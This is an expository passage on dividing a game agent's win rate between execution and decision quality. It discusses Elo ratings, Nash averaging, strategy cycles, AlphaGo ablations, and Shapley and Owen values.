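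To predict results within a cycle, Balduzzi and colleagues give each player extra numbers that describe its style. They tested this on eight Go programs, including Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, which together formed a cycle. Within that cycle, Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairs, while adding two style numbers per program gave the right favourite in all three.

The split means that an improvement can change an agent's rating, its style or both. In the example of attackers and builders, better execution and better decisions raise the average win rate equally in an evenly mixed pool, but they help against different opponents, which a single rating does not show.

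### Ratings that ignore duplicates

Balduzzi and colleagues also propose a rating method, Nash averaging, that duplicate players can't distort. The method is based on a contest in which two people each choose a player, or a random mixture of players, and try to get the best expected log-odds against the other's choice. At equilibrium, neither person can do better by changing their own mixture. If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the most evenly spread one. Each player's rating is its average log-odds against that mixture. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the two scissors players share the weight that one had before, and every player still gets a rating of zero.

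The choice of mixture can change an important conclusion. Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published scores for 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games, and the human tied with the best agents. They suggest that AI appeared superior in those results because the set of games was weighted towards ones that AI agents played well.

Nash averaging also has drawbacks. A small change in the results can abruptly change the equilibrium mixture. If the results contain no cycles and one player is the strongest, the method measures everyone against that player alone. The resulting scores may be a poor guide for a team whose agent will mostly face beginners. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that users may have good reasons to prefer a different mixture.

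Earlier methods of this kind worked only for two players with opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends them to more players and to games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. The method finds a joint pattern of play in which players would lose the most by switching strategy. A strategy's rating is the average change in payoff from switching to it, so ratings never exceed zero, and the strongest strategies have the highest ratings.

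More recent work has looked at near-copies as well as exact copies. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) gives a method whose results stay the same when someone adds a weaker version of an existing model. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reports a simulation in which adding eight near-copies to a field of eight agents generally increased errors in ranking the original eight across the methods tested.

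These methods stop duplicate opponents from changing the ratings, but adding an opponent with a new style can still change the share of the win rate attributed to execution.

### Where cycles are common

The choice of opponents would matter less if cycles were rare. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that how often cycles occur depends on skill. They picture a game as a shape whose height represents the strength of a strategy and whose width represents the amount of cycling at that level. Most games that people enjoy would be widest in the middle and narrow towards both ends, like a spinning top. Average players can win with many styles that counter one another, but fewer styles work at the highest level.

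To test this, they generated about 1,000 agents for each of several board games, including some that tried to lose, by varying how far ahead a search program looked and its random choices. For StarCraft II, they used agents from AlphaStar's training. In each game, they found the equilibrium mixture of agents, removed those agents, and repeated the process with the rest. The more agents in a mixture, the more cycling there is. All nine real games they tested had the predicted shape, but Blotto, a game theorists use to study how to divide forces, did not.

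The evidence depends on which strategies Czarnecki and colleagues sampled. Even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 strategies, so 1,000 agents are a tiny sample. They also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but the strategies in their proof use early moves to identify themselves and then win or lose on purpose. Nobody would play that way, so the proof gives little information about the cycles that a real agent would meet.

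*JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Most cycles involved players with average win rates between 40% and 60%. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a player who beats nearly everyone loses too rarely to be part of many cycles.

How closely players fit a clear order of strength also depends on the game. Bertrand and colleagues compared 4.7 million online chess games with 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games and found that chess came closer to such an order, even when they kept only pairs of StarCraft players with more than 200 games against each other. They combined each StarCraft player's results across all three races, so averaging may have hidden some differences in style.

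Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, strength and consistency. The log-odds of winning are the difference in strength multiplied by both players' consistencies. Suppose an agent gives up risky gambles, which doubles its consistency and leaves its strength unchanged. A 200-point lead over a weaker opponent then becomes a 400-point lead, and a 200-point deficit against a stronger one also doubles. The agent's win rate rises from 76% to 91% against the weaker opponent and falls from 24% to 9% against the stronger one. The same decision therefore changes the win rate by +15 or −15 percentage points, depending on the opponent, even without a cycle among the players.

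An apparent cycle can also result from too few games. *Game Arena* (2026), which ranks language models by their results in games against each other, found no cycles in its full data, but random samples of 1,000 games contained two on average. An analyst should therefore check that each result in a suspected cycle is statistically reliable.

Averaging can create cycles that are not due to chance. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) illustrates this with three raters, but it can also happen with maps in a game. Suppose the agents rank A, B, C on the first map, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. If the higher-ranked agent in each pair wins 76% of games, each map has a clear best agent, but the results averaged over the three maps form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 59% of the time.

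### Three agents against each other and against people

Opponents may have changed a ranking in a recent experiment at the games company Electronic Arts. For *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) built a shooter in which two teams of two fight over a small zone. A team wins by holding the zone for a total of eight seconds and loses half its progress whenever one of its players dies. If neither team wins within a minute, the game is a draw.

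The study compared three kinds of agent. The first was a single policy, one neural network trained on the whole game. The second was a behaviour tree, a set of handwritten rules in order of priority. The third was a planner, in which a language model (Gemma 3 27B) chose one of four separately trained skills for each player about twice a second. The skills were moving to the zone, fighting, defending the zone and retreating to recover health. Each pair of agent types played 1,000 games, and each type played 90 games against human teams.

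| | Behaviour tree | Planner | Single policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills per death | 0.41 | 0.90 | 2.07 |
| Shots on target | 96% | 32% | 56% |
| Wins against the behaviour tree | – | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| Wins against the planner | 51.5% | – | 19.2% |
| Wins against the single policy | 72.2% | 67.0% | – |
| Wins against human teams | 13.3% | 25.6% | 1.1% |

The single policy got about two kills per death but had the lowest win rate against every kind of opponent. Several human opponents said it shot from a distance and rarely contested the zone. Using kills per death to measure ability would put the three agents in almost the reverse of their order by win rate against the other programs.

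The behaviour tree narrowly beat the planner, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.103). Against people, the planner won nearly twice as often as the tree. Both comparisons correctly describe the games played, but a different agent did better in each.

The results among the three programs fit a single rating scale well. With draws counted as half a win, the tree led the single policy by 217 Elo points and the planner led the single policy by 181, so the tree should have led the planner by 36. It led by 18, which is within sampling error of 36. The human teams are harder to fit on this scale. With draws counted as losses, the planner's odds of beating the human teams were 2.2 times the tree's, which corresponds to a lead of about 140 points for the planner.

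That lead is uncertain. The planner won 23 of its 90 games against people and the tree won 12. If the games were independent, two equally good agents would show a gap this large by chance about 4% of the time. But the study had only 15 participants, so the games were not independent and the evidence is weaker than that. The planner may also be slightly better than the tree against both kinds of opponent.

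If the difference is real, one possible reason is that people could predict the tree more easily. Several participants noticed that its players always went for health at a certain point. The planner varied how it switched between skills more, and nine of the 15 participants chose it as the most humanlike. A program that follows fixed rules or a trained policy can't detect such a habit during a match and adapt to it, so being predictable may be less of a disadvantage against programs than against people.

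The experiment can't show how much of any difference came from decisions, because the agents differed in several ways. Their accuracy ranged from 32% to 96%, and accuracy depends on judgment as well as aim, since the tree fired a median of 26 shots per game and the planner fired 81. The single policy used only what each player could observe, while the tree and the planner had information about the whole game. The single policy also trained under different conditions from the others, first against itself and then against a simple scripted team that never retreated, which may have taught it habits that better opponents could exploit.

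### Opponents who learn

Human opponents also change with practice. The two professional testers in the Quake III experiment needed six hours to find a winning strategy on the fixed map. Jaderberg and colleagues had chosen a particularly complex map that the agents had not seen in training. The testers played exploratory games and drew maps of the agents' usual routes to avoid those routes.

Even after 12 hours of practice in total, the testers won only 25% of games on changing maps and drew 6.3%. With draws counted as half a win, the agents scored 72%, which corresponds to a lead of 163 Elo points. On the fixed map, the testers were ahead.

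The agents did even better in an earlier tournament against 40 people with experience of first-person games, where no all-human team beat a pair of agents. The human players had only a few games each, couldn't talk to their teammates and didn't know which opponents were agents. The testers were also professionals, so the two groups differed in more than practice.

The agents' execution and their rule for choosing actions stayed the same over those six hours on the fixed map, but their habits became a weakness because the testers had learned them. The agents' accurate tagging probably helped them less too, since players who avoid an agent's routes give it fewer chances to tag them. A four-cell table measured in the first hour could therefore differ from one measured in the sixth, even with the same agents, map and two people.

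## How does the Shapley value divide the credit?

Even after an analyst has fixed the scale, the baseline and the opponents, the four results can contain an interaction that neither execution nor decisions produced alone. The Shapley value is a widely used rule for dividing this interaction between them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for people who cooperate and then have to divide the proceeds. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described it as each player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

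*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament of 100 members in which parties A and B have 49 each and party C has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together, but none can pass one alone. Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time in random order. The second party to join turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so it gets the credit. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third, even though C is much smaller than the others.

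For a game agent, the improvements take the place of the parties, and the win rate takes the place of the vote.

### The formula and the four axioms

Suppose there are n factors. Let v(S) be the result when the factors in group S are improved and all the others stay at baseline. The Shapley value of factor i is

φ(i) = sum, over every group S that leaves out i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

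Here |S| is the number of factors in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since those members can be arranged in |S|! ways and the factors after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The second bracket is what factor i adds to S. The formula therefore averages what i adds over every possible order.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms, set out in *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007). Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the whole gain. Symmetry requires equal credit for two factors that add the same amount to every group. The null-player axiom gives no credit to a factor that never changes the result. Additivity requires that if a result is the sum of two others, such as total wins across two tournaments, each factor's credit is the sum of its credits for those two results.

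Many presentations of the Shapley value set the result with no factors to zero. Beechey and colleagues subtract that result instead. This suits game agents better, because an agent with neither improvement still wins some games. In the invented table at the start, the rule therefore divides the gain of 85 percentage points, not the full 95% win rate.

The axioms exclude some obvious alternatives. Giving the whole interaction to whichever factor comes last breaks symmetry, because two equally useful factors would get different amounts of credit. Always splitting the gain in half breaks the null-player axiom, because a useless factor would get half the credit.

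Additivity is harder to defend as fair. Serrano calls it the axiom with the least normative content and regards it as a mathematical convenience. But Young showed in 1985 that the same rule can be derived without it. His version keeps efficiency and symmetry, and replaces the other two axioms with the condition that a factor's credit depends only on what it adds to each group.

### Two factors

With two factors there are only two orders, so execution's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last:

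φ(execution) = ½(v10 − v00) + ½(v11 − v01) = (v10 − v00) + ½ × interaction

In the same way,

φ(decisions) = (v01 − v00) + ½ × interaction

Each factor therefore gets the gain it produces alone plus half the interaction.

The axioms lead to the same answer and explain why the interaction splits in half. Any four-cell table is the sum of the baseline result and three pieces. Execution's solo gain appears whenever execution is improved, decisions' solo gain appears whenever decisions are improved, and the interaction appears only when both are. Decisions make no difference to execution's solo gain, so the null-player axiom and efficiency give all of it to execution. Decisions' solo gain goes to decisions for the same reason. The two factors play identical parts in the interaction, so symmetry and efficiency give half to each. Additivity then allows the analyst to add up each factor's shares.

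In the invented table, execution alone adds 0.60, decisions alone add 0.70 and the interaction is −0.45. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, so execution gets 0.60 − 0.225 = 0.375 and decisions get 0.70 − 0.225 = 0.475. These add up to 0.85, and execution's share is 44%.

A large positive interaction brings the shares close together, even if one factor does much more alone, because the Shapley value splits the interaction equally. Better execution alone raised the win rate from 5% to 10%, better decisions alone raised it from 5% to 15%, and both together raised it to 80%. The separate gains were 5 and 10 percentage points, so the interaction was the remaining 60 points of the 75-point gain. Execution therefore gets 5 + 30 = 35 points and decisions get 10 + 30 = 40.

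### Which of two factors ranks first?

Subtracting one Shapley value from the other removes the interaction and the baseline:

φ(execution) − φ(decisions) = v10 − v01

So execution gets more credit than decision quality exactly when the agent with only better execution does better than the agent with only better decisions. Converting win rates to Elo against a single opponent, or applying any other increasing rescaling, keeps those two results in the same order, so it can't change which factor gets more credit.

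It can change the shares. Dividing by the total gain gives

execution's share = ½ + (v10 − v01)/(2(v11 − v00))

In the invented table, execution's share is 44% in win rate, 45% in Elo, and only 10% on one of the scales constructed earlier to remove the interaction. But no increasing scale can make execution's share larger than that of decisions.

This ranking is easy to measure because it needs only two of the four agents, but it still depends on the baselines. A slower execution baseline usually lowers v01, the result for good decisions with baseline execution, and leaves v10 unchanged. An analyst can therefore often make execution rank first by choosing a slow enough baseline.

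### Two position evaluators in AlphaGo

Published experiments on game agents rarely fill all four cells, but one in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) does. It tested versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with different parts switched off. The two parts in this example are both ways of judging who is winning, so both belong to decision quality. The example therefore only shows how the arithmetic works on real results, not how to divide credit between mechanics and strategy.

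AlphaGo's policy network proposed promising moves, and a tree search looked ahead along them. The program used two evaluators to judge the positions it reached. The value network estimated the winner directly from the board. Rollouts played the game to the end with a fast, simple rule for choosing moves, and recorded who won. The full program gave the two estimates equal weight.

All four versions below used the policy network. Silver and colleagues rated them in a tournament with five seconds per move. Crazy Stone, the strongest commercial Go program in the tournament, started some games with four handicap stones, which are extra stones on the board.

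| Evaluators | Elo rating | Wins against Crazy Stone | Wins against Crazy Stone with handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,517 | 8% | 0% |
| Value network | 2,177 | 74% | 12% |
| Rollouts | 2,416 | 98% | 53% |
| Both | 2,890 | 100% | 77% |

The value network raises the Elo rating by 660 points (2,177 − 1,517) if it is added first and by 474 (2,890 − 2,416) if it is added last. Its Shapley value is the average, 567 points, or 41% of the total gain of 1,373. The same steps apply to the win rates.

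| | Elo points | Percentage points against Crazy Stone | Percentage points with handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network, added first | 660 | 66 | 12 |
| Value network, added last | 474 | 2 | 24 |
| Value network, Shapley value | 567 | 34 | 18 |
| Rollouts, Shapley value | 806 | 58 | 59 |
| Value network's share | 41% | 37% | 23% |
| Interaction | −186 | −64 | +12 |

Rollouts rank first in all three columns because the rollout-only version did better than the value-network-only version each time. In games between the two, the rollout-only version won 61%.

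The value network's share of 37% against Crazy Stone is the average of very different numbers. The network accounts for 72% of the gain if it comes first and 2% if it comes last. (Whether such an average is useful is a question for the objections to the method.)

The interaction of −64 points against Crazy Stone is not evidence that the evaluators overlap, because with win rates of 8%, 74% and 98% in the other three cells, even a perfect score in the fourth gives −64. The handicap games left more room for improvement, and the interaction there was +12. But combining the 95% intervals that Silver and colleagues give for the four win rates puts this interaction roughly between −1 and +26, so it could be zero.

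The shares move towards one half when the opponent is weak or very strong. Against Pachi, a weaker program, the four win rates were 55%, 99%, 100% and 100%, which gives the value network 49% of the credit. Either evaluator alone was enough to win nearly every game, so their win rates barely differed. Based on the ratings, the full version would win about one game in 600 against an opponent rated 4,000, and the other versions would win almost none. Nearly all of the gain would come from interaction, and the value network's share would be 48%.

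Shares also become meaningless when the total gain is close to zero. Against another program, Zen, the recorded win rates were 100%, 84%, 98% and 99%, in the same order. The total gain is −1 point, and the formula gives the value network a share of 750%. The 100% for the version with neither evaluator has a 95% interval from 65% to 100%, so it probably comes from a few games. It also conflicts with that version's rating, which implies a win rate of about 11%.

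### Combining opponents

Additivity matters when an analyst combines results against different opponents. Suppose AlphaGo plays all its games against Crazy Stone, half without a handicap and half with one. The value network's Shapley value is 34 percentage points without the handicap and 18 with it, for an average of 26. Calculating the Shapley value from the averaged win rates also gives 26.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. For example, an analyst might divide the total gain in proportion to what each evaluator adds alone. The value network would then get 38.9 points without the handicap and 14.2 with it, for an average of 26.6. If the analyst averaged the win rates first, it would get 29.8.

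The agreement holds for points of win rate, but percentage shares don't average this way. The value network's share in the combined games is 31%, while the plain average of 37% and 23% is 30%. The gap grows when the total gains differ more. The agreement also doesn't hold for average win rates converted to Elo.

### Which Elo formula fits the AlphaGo results?

Like the AlphaStar paper, the AlphaGo paper prints the formula for converting ratings to win rates with e in place of 10. But the caption of its tournament chart gives a 79% chance of winning for a lead of 230 points, which fits the usual formula, while the printed formula gives 64%.

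The recorded games against Crazy Stone, which had a rating of 1,929, also support the usual formula.

| Evaluators | Recorded win rate | Predicted with 10 | Predicted with e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8% | 9% | 26% |
| Value network | 74% | 81% | 65% |
| Rollouts | 98% | 94% | 77% |
| Both | 100% | 99.6% | 92% |

Even the usual formula does worse in the handicap games. It predicts win rates of 0%, 12%, 35% and 89%, but the recorded rates were 0%, 12%, 53% and 77%. The last two differences are too large to be sampling error alone. The formula predicts an interaction of +43 percentage points and a 37% share for the value network, while the recorded results give +12 points and 23%. A single rating per version cannot reflect that the rollout version did unusually well in these games and the full version unusually badly. To divide the win rate against a particular opponent, an analyst should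 therefore use recorded results against that opponent where enough games exist.

### Why is the Elo interaction negative?

The −186 Elo points can't be a ceiling effect. The version with neither evaluator may explain much of the figure. Silver and colleagues note that this version does no search and plays a move that the policy network proposes.

Adding the first evaluator therefore also switches on the tree search, so whichever evaluator comes first gets credit for the search. The value network adds 660 points when it comes first, which includes the effect of the search. It adds 474 points on its own when it comes last, because rollouts have already switched on the search. Rollouts likewise add 899 points when they come first and 713 when they come last.

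The interaction would disappear if the baseline were a version with search but no useful evaluator, rated 1,703, which is 186 points above the version without search. The value network would then add 474 points whether it was added before or after rollouts, and its share would be 40%. If the search-only version were rated above 1,703, the interaction would be positive. Silver and colleagues didn't test such a version, and it might not be much stronger than the policy network alone, because a search needs some way to judge the positions it finds. Rollouts would still get 239 points more credit than the value network whatever the baseline's rating, because the baseline cancels out of the difference.

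Silver and colleagues call the two evaluators complementary because the version with both won at least 95% of its games against the other versions. The interaction between them could still be negative, because the combination can be much stronger than either evaluator alone and still improve play by less than the sum of their separate gains.

Hardware also differed between the versions. The full version and the version with only the value network each used two graphics processors for the policy network and six for the value network. The version with only rollouts used all eight for the policy network, and the version with neither evaluator used none. Adding the value network last therefore took six processors away from the policy network, and the gain of 474 points includes the effect of that loss.

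The size of the loss is unknown. In a separate test with two seconds per move, the full program lost 40 points when it was cut from eight graphics processors to four, and 709 when it was cut from eight to one. The policy network's loss may therefore have been small if it had only some of its processors taken away, or large if it had most of them taken away. Keeping its share constant would have made the comparison cleaner but left processors idle in the rollout version. As with a retrained limit, the experimenters had to choose between changing one thing at a time and letting each version use its resources fully.

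### When three factors change places

The ranking result for two factors breaks down with three. For factors i and j and a third factor k, subtracting the Shapley values gives

φ(i) − φ(j) = ½[v(i) − v(j)] + ½[v(i and k) − v(j and k)]

The first bracket compares i with j when k is at baseline, and the second compares them when k is improved. If i is higher in both comparisons, it ranks above j on every increasing scale. If each is higher in one, the order depends on the sizes of the two differences, which can change with the scale.

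This happened in AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues also tested versions in which a simpler rule replaced the policy network. The value network was a better evaluator than rollouts without the policy network, but a worse one with the policy network. The last column below converts the ratings to win rates against Pachi, which was rated 1,298.

| Version | Elo rating | Predicted win rate against Pachi |
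|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, no policy network | 1,457 | 71.4% |
| Value network, no policy network | 1,655 | 88.6% |
| Rollouts, with policy network | 2,416 | 99.8% |
| Value network, with policy network | 2,177 | 99.4% |

In Elo, rollouts are 198 points behind the value network without the policy network and 239 ahead with it, so they rank first by an average of 20.5 points. In predicted win rate, they are 17.2 percentage points behind and 0.5 ahead, so they rank second by an average of 8.4. The ceiling on win rate shrinks rollouts' advantage to almost nothing but leaves most of their disadvantage. The tournament did not include the version with none of the three parts, but its result cancels out of the comparison.

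The policy network ranks first in Elo, 80 points above rollouts and about 100 above the value network. In predicted win rate against Pachi, it drops to second, the value network rises from last to first, and rollouts come third.

The value network also leads rollouts by 4 points in the recorded games against Pachi. But the 20.5-point lead in Elo is small, and the version with the value network and no policy network played few games, so its 87% win rate against Pachi has an interval from 68% to 95%. These results are stronger evidence that the order can depend on the scale than that either evaluator contributed more.

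The same could happen when someone splits execution into speed and accuracy and compares each with decision quality. Speed might matter more than good decisions for an inaccurate agent and less for an accurate one, and their ranking would then depend on the scale.

### Shapley values for language-model agents

With five factors, an exact calculation needs 2^5 = 32 versions of an agent. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports such a calculation for agents built on a small language model with five optional components. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the Shapley values were +0.177 for tool use, +0.028 for reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. The 95% interval for planning was −0.055 to −0.003, entirely below zero.

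The five values add up to 0.164, and because some of them are negative, tool use accounts for 108% of the total gain. The paper instead gives 70%, which is tool use's share of the sum when the minus signs are dropped before adding. A percentage calculated this way can't exceed 100%, but it isn't a share of the improvement.

A Shapley value also averages over combinations that nobody would choose to build. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the agent with tool use, reasoning and reflection answered 43% of 100 questions correctly, while the agent with all five components answered 24%. Planning had a Shapley value of −0.057, but adding it to the other four components cut accuracy from 42% to 24%. A developer deciding whether to remove planning from the full agent needs that 18-point difference.

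*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) comes closer to measuring the division between execution and decisions. It calculates Shapley values for the planning, reasoning and action modules of language-model agents, and finds that in mathematics, particularly geometry, carrying out procedures precisely mattered more than strategic planning. To check the values, the researchers had the language model o1-mini score each module's work on algebra problems. Across the models they tested, the correlation between these scores and the Shapley values was 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action. This suggests that a model with a higher Shapley value for planning usually plans better. The check doesn't test how credit is divided between planning and action, because doubling every planning value would leave all three correlations unchanged.

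## Where do Shapley-style decompositions fail?

The Shapley value splits the interaction between execution and decisions equally, which can make opposite situations look the same. Suppose an agent always loses if neither its execution nor its decisions improve. Against a weak opponent, either improvement alone is enough to win every game, but against a strong opponent, the agent needs both. In each case, the Shapley value credits half of the gain in win rate to execution and half to decisions.

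| Opponent | Neither | Execution only | Decisions only | Both | Interaction | Execution's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| Strong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 50% |

Execution gets half the credit in both rows. Without its better execution, the agent would still beat the weak opponent every time but would lose every game to the strong one.

The argument for the equal split is the symmetry axiom. Swapping the labels "execution" and "decisions" leaves both rows unchanged, so nothing in the results favours either one. This is a strong argument when people have to divide something. If a studio offers a bonus for beating the strong opponent, and the win took both its control team and its strategy team, the studio has to pay out the whole bonus, and equal halves are hard to object to. An agent's win rate doesn't have to be divided between execution and decisions,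 so there may be no shares to assign.

### Can joint causes have shares?

The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that an effect cannot always be divided among its joint causes. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. In 1988 the philosopher Elliott Sober suggested that it makes sense to ask how much each cause contributed only if the causes are commensurable in the way they produce the effect. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) includes an example that meets this condition. Physicists can ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, because separate laws give the size of each force.

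Win rate can be divided between execution and decision quality only if each improvement adds the same number of percentage points with and without the other. Measuring both in percentage points doesn't guarantee this. Two bricklayers each add a fixed amount to a wall's height, just as two forces each add a fixed amount to the total force on an object. But mixing mortar and laying bricks produce the wall only in combination, so its whole height comes from their interaction and can't be divided between them.

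Most agents probably fall between these cases. In the earlier example, where the win rate rose from 5% to 80%, the two improvements made separately added a total of only 15 points. Lewontin's objection applies only to the other 60 points, which required both improvements. Execution's Shapley value is 35 points, and 30 of them are its half of those 60.

The same problem occurs in machine learning, where researchers use Shapley values to explain a model's predictions. The players are the model's input features, such as a loan applicant's income and age, and the result to divide is the prediction. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) considers a model that multiplies its inputs together. If the inputs are independent and each averages zero, they all get equal credit, even when one is much larger than the others. The equal split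 follows from the multiplication alone, so it gives no information about the particular inputs.

### Splitting execution into speed and accuracy

The result also depends on how many factors the analyst lists. Against the strong opponent, execution and decisions each get 1/2. If the analyst splits execution into speed and accuracy, and the agent needs both as well as good decisions to win, whichever of the three is added last turns a loss into a win and gets the credit. Each is added last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3, and execution's total rises to 2/3 even though the agent and the opponent haven't changed. If the analyst splits execution into four necessary parts, execution gets 4/5.

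The effect is smaller in less extreme cases. In the invented table at the start, better decisions add 0.70 to the win rate with baseline execution and 0.25 with improved execution, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.475. With three factors, decisions come first, second and last equally often. The analyst therefore also needs m, the average amount that decisions add when the agent has only better speed or only better accuracy:

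φ(decisions) = (0.70 + m + 0.25)/3

If m is 0.55, the share credited to decisions is 0.50, and execution's total falls from 0.375 to 0.35. If m is 0.475, splitting execution doesn't change either total.

Listing the same factor twice can even reverse the ranking. Suppose an analyst enters one improvement in execution under two names, and either name alone switches it on. Then m is 0.25, because the agent already has its full execution after the first name. Decisions get 0.40 and execution gets 0.45, so execution's share rises from 44% to 53%. Kumar and colleagues show that duplicate features have this effect in machine learning. They warn that two fairness audits of the same model could give different results if only one lists a harmless feature that is perfectly correlated with a sensitive one.

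The split can also depend on the size of the steps in which the factors change. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes cutting every factor into many small steps and averaging over the orders of those steps. For smooth functions, the split approaches that of a different rule, Aumann-Shapley. In the paper's example, the outcome is the cube of the sum of two factors, which rise from 0 to 5 and from 0 to 1, so the total is 216. The ordinary Shapley value gives the larger factor 170 (79%), while Aumann-Shapley gives it 180 (83%). An analyst who raises an agent's speed and planning gradually could therefore get a different split from one who raises each in a single jump.

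### The Owen value

The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a solution to the grouping problem in 1977. The analyst first puts the factors into groups, then uses the Shapley value twice, once to divide the total among the groups and again to divide each group's share among its members (Calvo and Gutiérrez, 2013).

This is equivalent to averaging only over orders in which a group's members arrive together. With speed and accuracy in one group, four of the six orders remain. Decisions come last in two of the four, so they get 1/2. Speed and accuracy each come last in one, so they get 1/4 each, and execution's total is again 1/2.

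He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give the general formula. Suppose there are m groups, and factor i belongs to a group with b members. Let R be a set of other groups with all their members improved, and let S be a set of other members of i's own group. Then

Owen value of i = sum, over every R and S, of [|R|!(m − |R| − 1)!/m!] × [|S|!(b − |S| − 1)!/b!] × [v(R, S and i) − v(R and S)]

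The first bracket is the fraction of group orders in which exactly the groups in R come before i's group. The second is the corresponding fraction for orders of the members within i's group. The values of a group's members always add up to the group's Shapley value in the game between groups, so execution in the invented table gets 0.375 however many parts the analyst splits it into.

Owen's axioms weaken the symmetry requirement. They require equal credit for equivalent factors within a group and equal totals for equivalent groups, but not equal credit for equivalent factors in different groups. Speed and decisions are equally necessary against the strong opponent, yet speed gets 1/4 and decisions get 1/2.

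Sundararajan and Najmi criticise Deep SHAP, which produces these same numbers by passing credit backwards through a neural network one layer at a time. If a model multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1 and with baselines of 0, the two it multiplies first get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2, although the order of multiplication never changes the product. Their objection is sound, because the grouping there depends only on how someone wrote the program. An analyst asked about execution has a better reason to group speed and accuracy.

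The analyst must still choose the groups. If they treat execution, battle tactics and economic planning as three groups, and the agent needs all three to win, execution gets 1/3 of the credit. Averaging over the possible groupings doesn't avoid the choice. *The Shapley Value, the Owen Value, and the Veil of Ignorance* (2009) shows that an average that treats all factors alike gives the ordinary Shapley value, so speed and accuracy together get 2/3 again.

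Researchers also disagree about how to value a group. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025) compare three methods in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*. The methods give the following results when the agent needs speed, accuracy and good decisions.

| Method | Value of speed and accuracy together |
|---|---|
| Add their Shapley values | 2/3 |
| Merge them into one factor | 1/2 |
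| Remove them one at a time and add their values | 1/3 |

In the last row, speed is worth 1/3 when the analyst removes it, and accuracy is then worth nothing because the agent can no longer win. Kępczyński and Skibski prefer this method because it accounts for overlap. In their example, players A and B together produce one unit of a good, while C and D together produce another. Adding and merging both give the pair A and B the same value as the pair A and C. But losing A and B stops only one unit, while losing A and C stops both, and removing players one at a time gives the second pair twice the value. However, the values needn't add up to the total, which is a drawback for dividing credit. Here execution and decisions get 1/3 each, and the remaining 1/3 is unassigned.

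### Cells that nobody can fill

The formula needs a result for every combination, including some that nobody can build. Expert StarCraft plans come from people who play at human speed. No expert plans exist for an agent limited to two actions in five seconds, because no expert plays under that limit. Giving such an agent a professional's plans would test how badly it carries out plans made for someone else. (Retraining the agent would change its decisions too.)

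A missing cell can leave the Shapley values very uncertain. Suppose that, in the invented table, nobody could build the agent with better decisions and baseline execution, so its win rate, v01, is unknown. If neither improvement ever lowers the win rate, v01 could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.95. Execution's Shapley value would be 0.725 (85% of the total gain) at the low end of that range and 0.30 (35%) at the high end.

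*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) makes the same objection to Shapley explanations of models. In the original theory, any set of players can form a coalition, but in an explanation some sets of features should not count. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third input is always the product of the first two. Some methods of calculating Shapley values change one input without changing the others, which produces cases that break this rule. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's predictions for them may mean little. Kumar and colleagues also describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated illegally on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanations made them look fair.

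One response is to leave out the orders that pass through impossible combinations. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal of this kind, asymmetric Shapley values, which can require causes to come before their effects. In the invented table, if an agent must execute better before it can make better decisions, only one order remains. Execution is improved first and again gets 71%, but now there is a reason for the order. Kumar and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on how much the analyst already knows about the causes.

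### What question does the average answer?

Even when a win rate exists for every combination of components, few people may need the Shapley value, because it averages over those combinations and developers usually know which components their program already has. AlphaGo's value network added 66 percentage points to its win rate against Crazy Stone without rollouts and 2 points with them, so its Shapley value was 34 points. That is the expected gain from adding the network if a coin toss had decided whether the program already had rollouts.

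Kumar and colleagues make a similar point using research on how people explain events. People usually contrast what happened with one particular alternative, and some contrasts matter more to them than others. An average over all these contrasts may not answer any question people asked.

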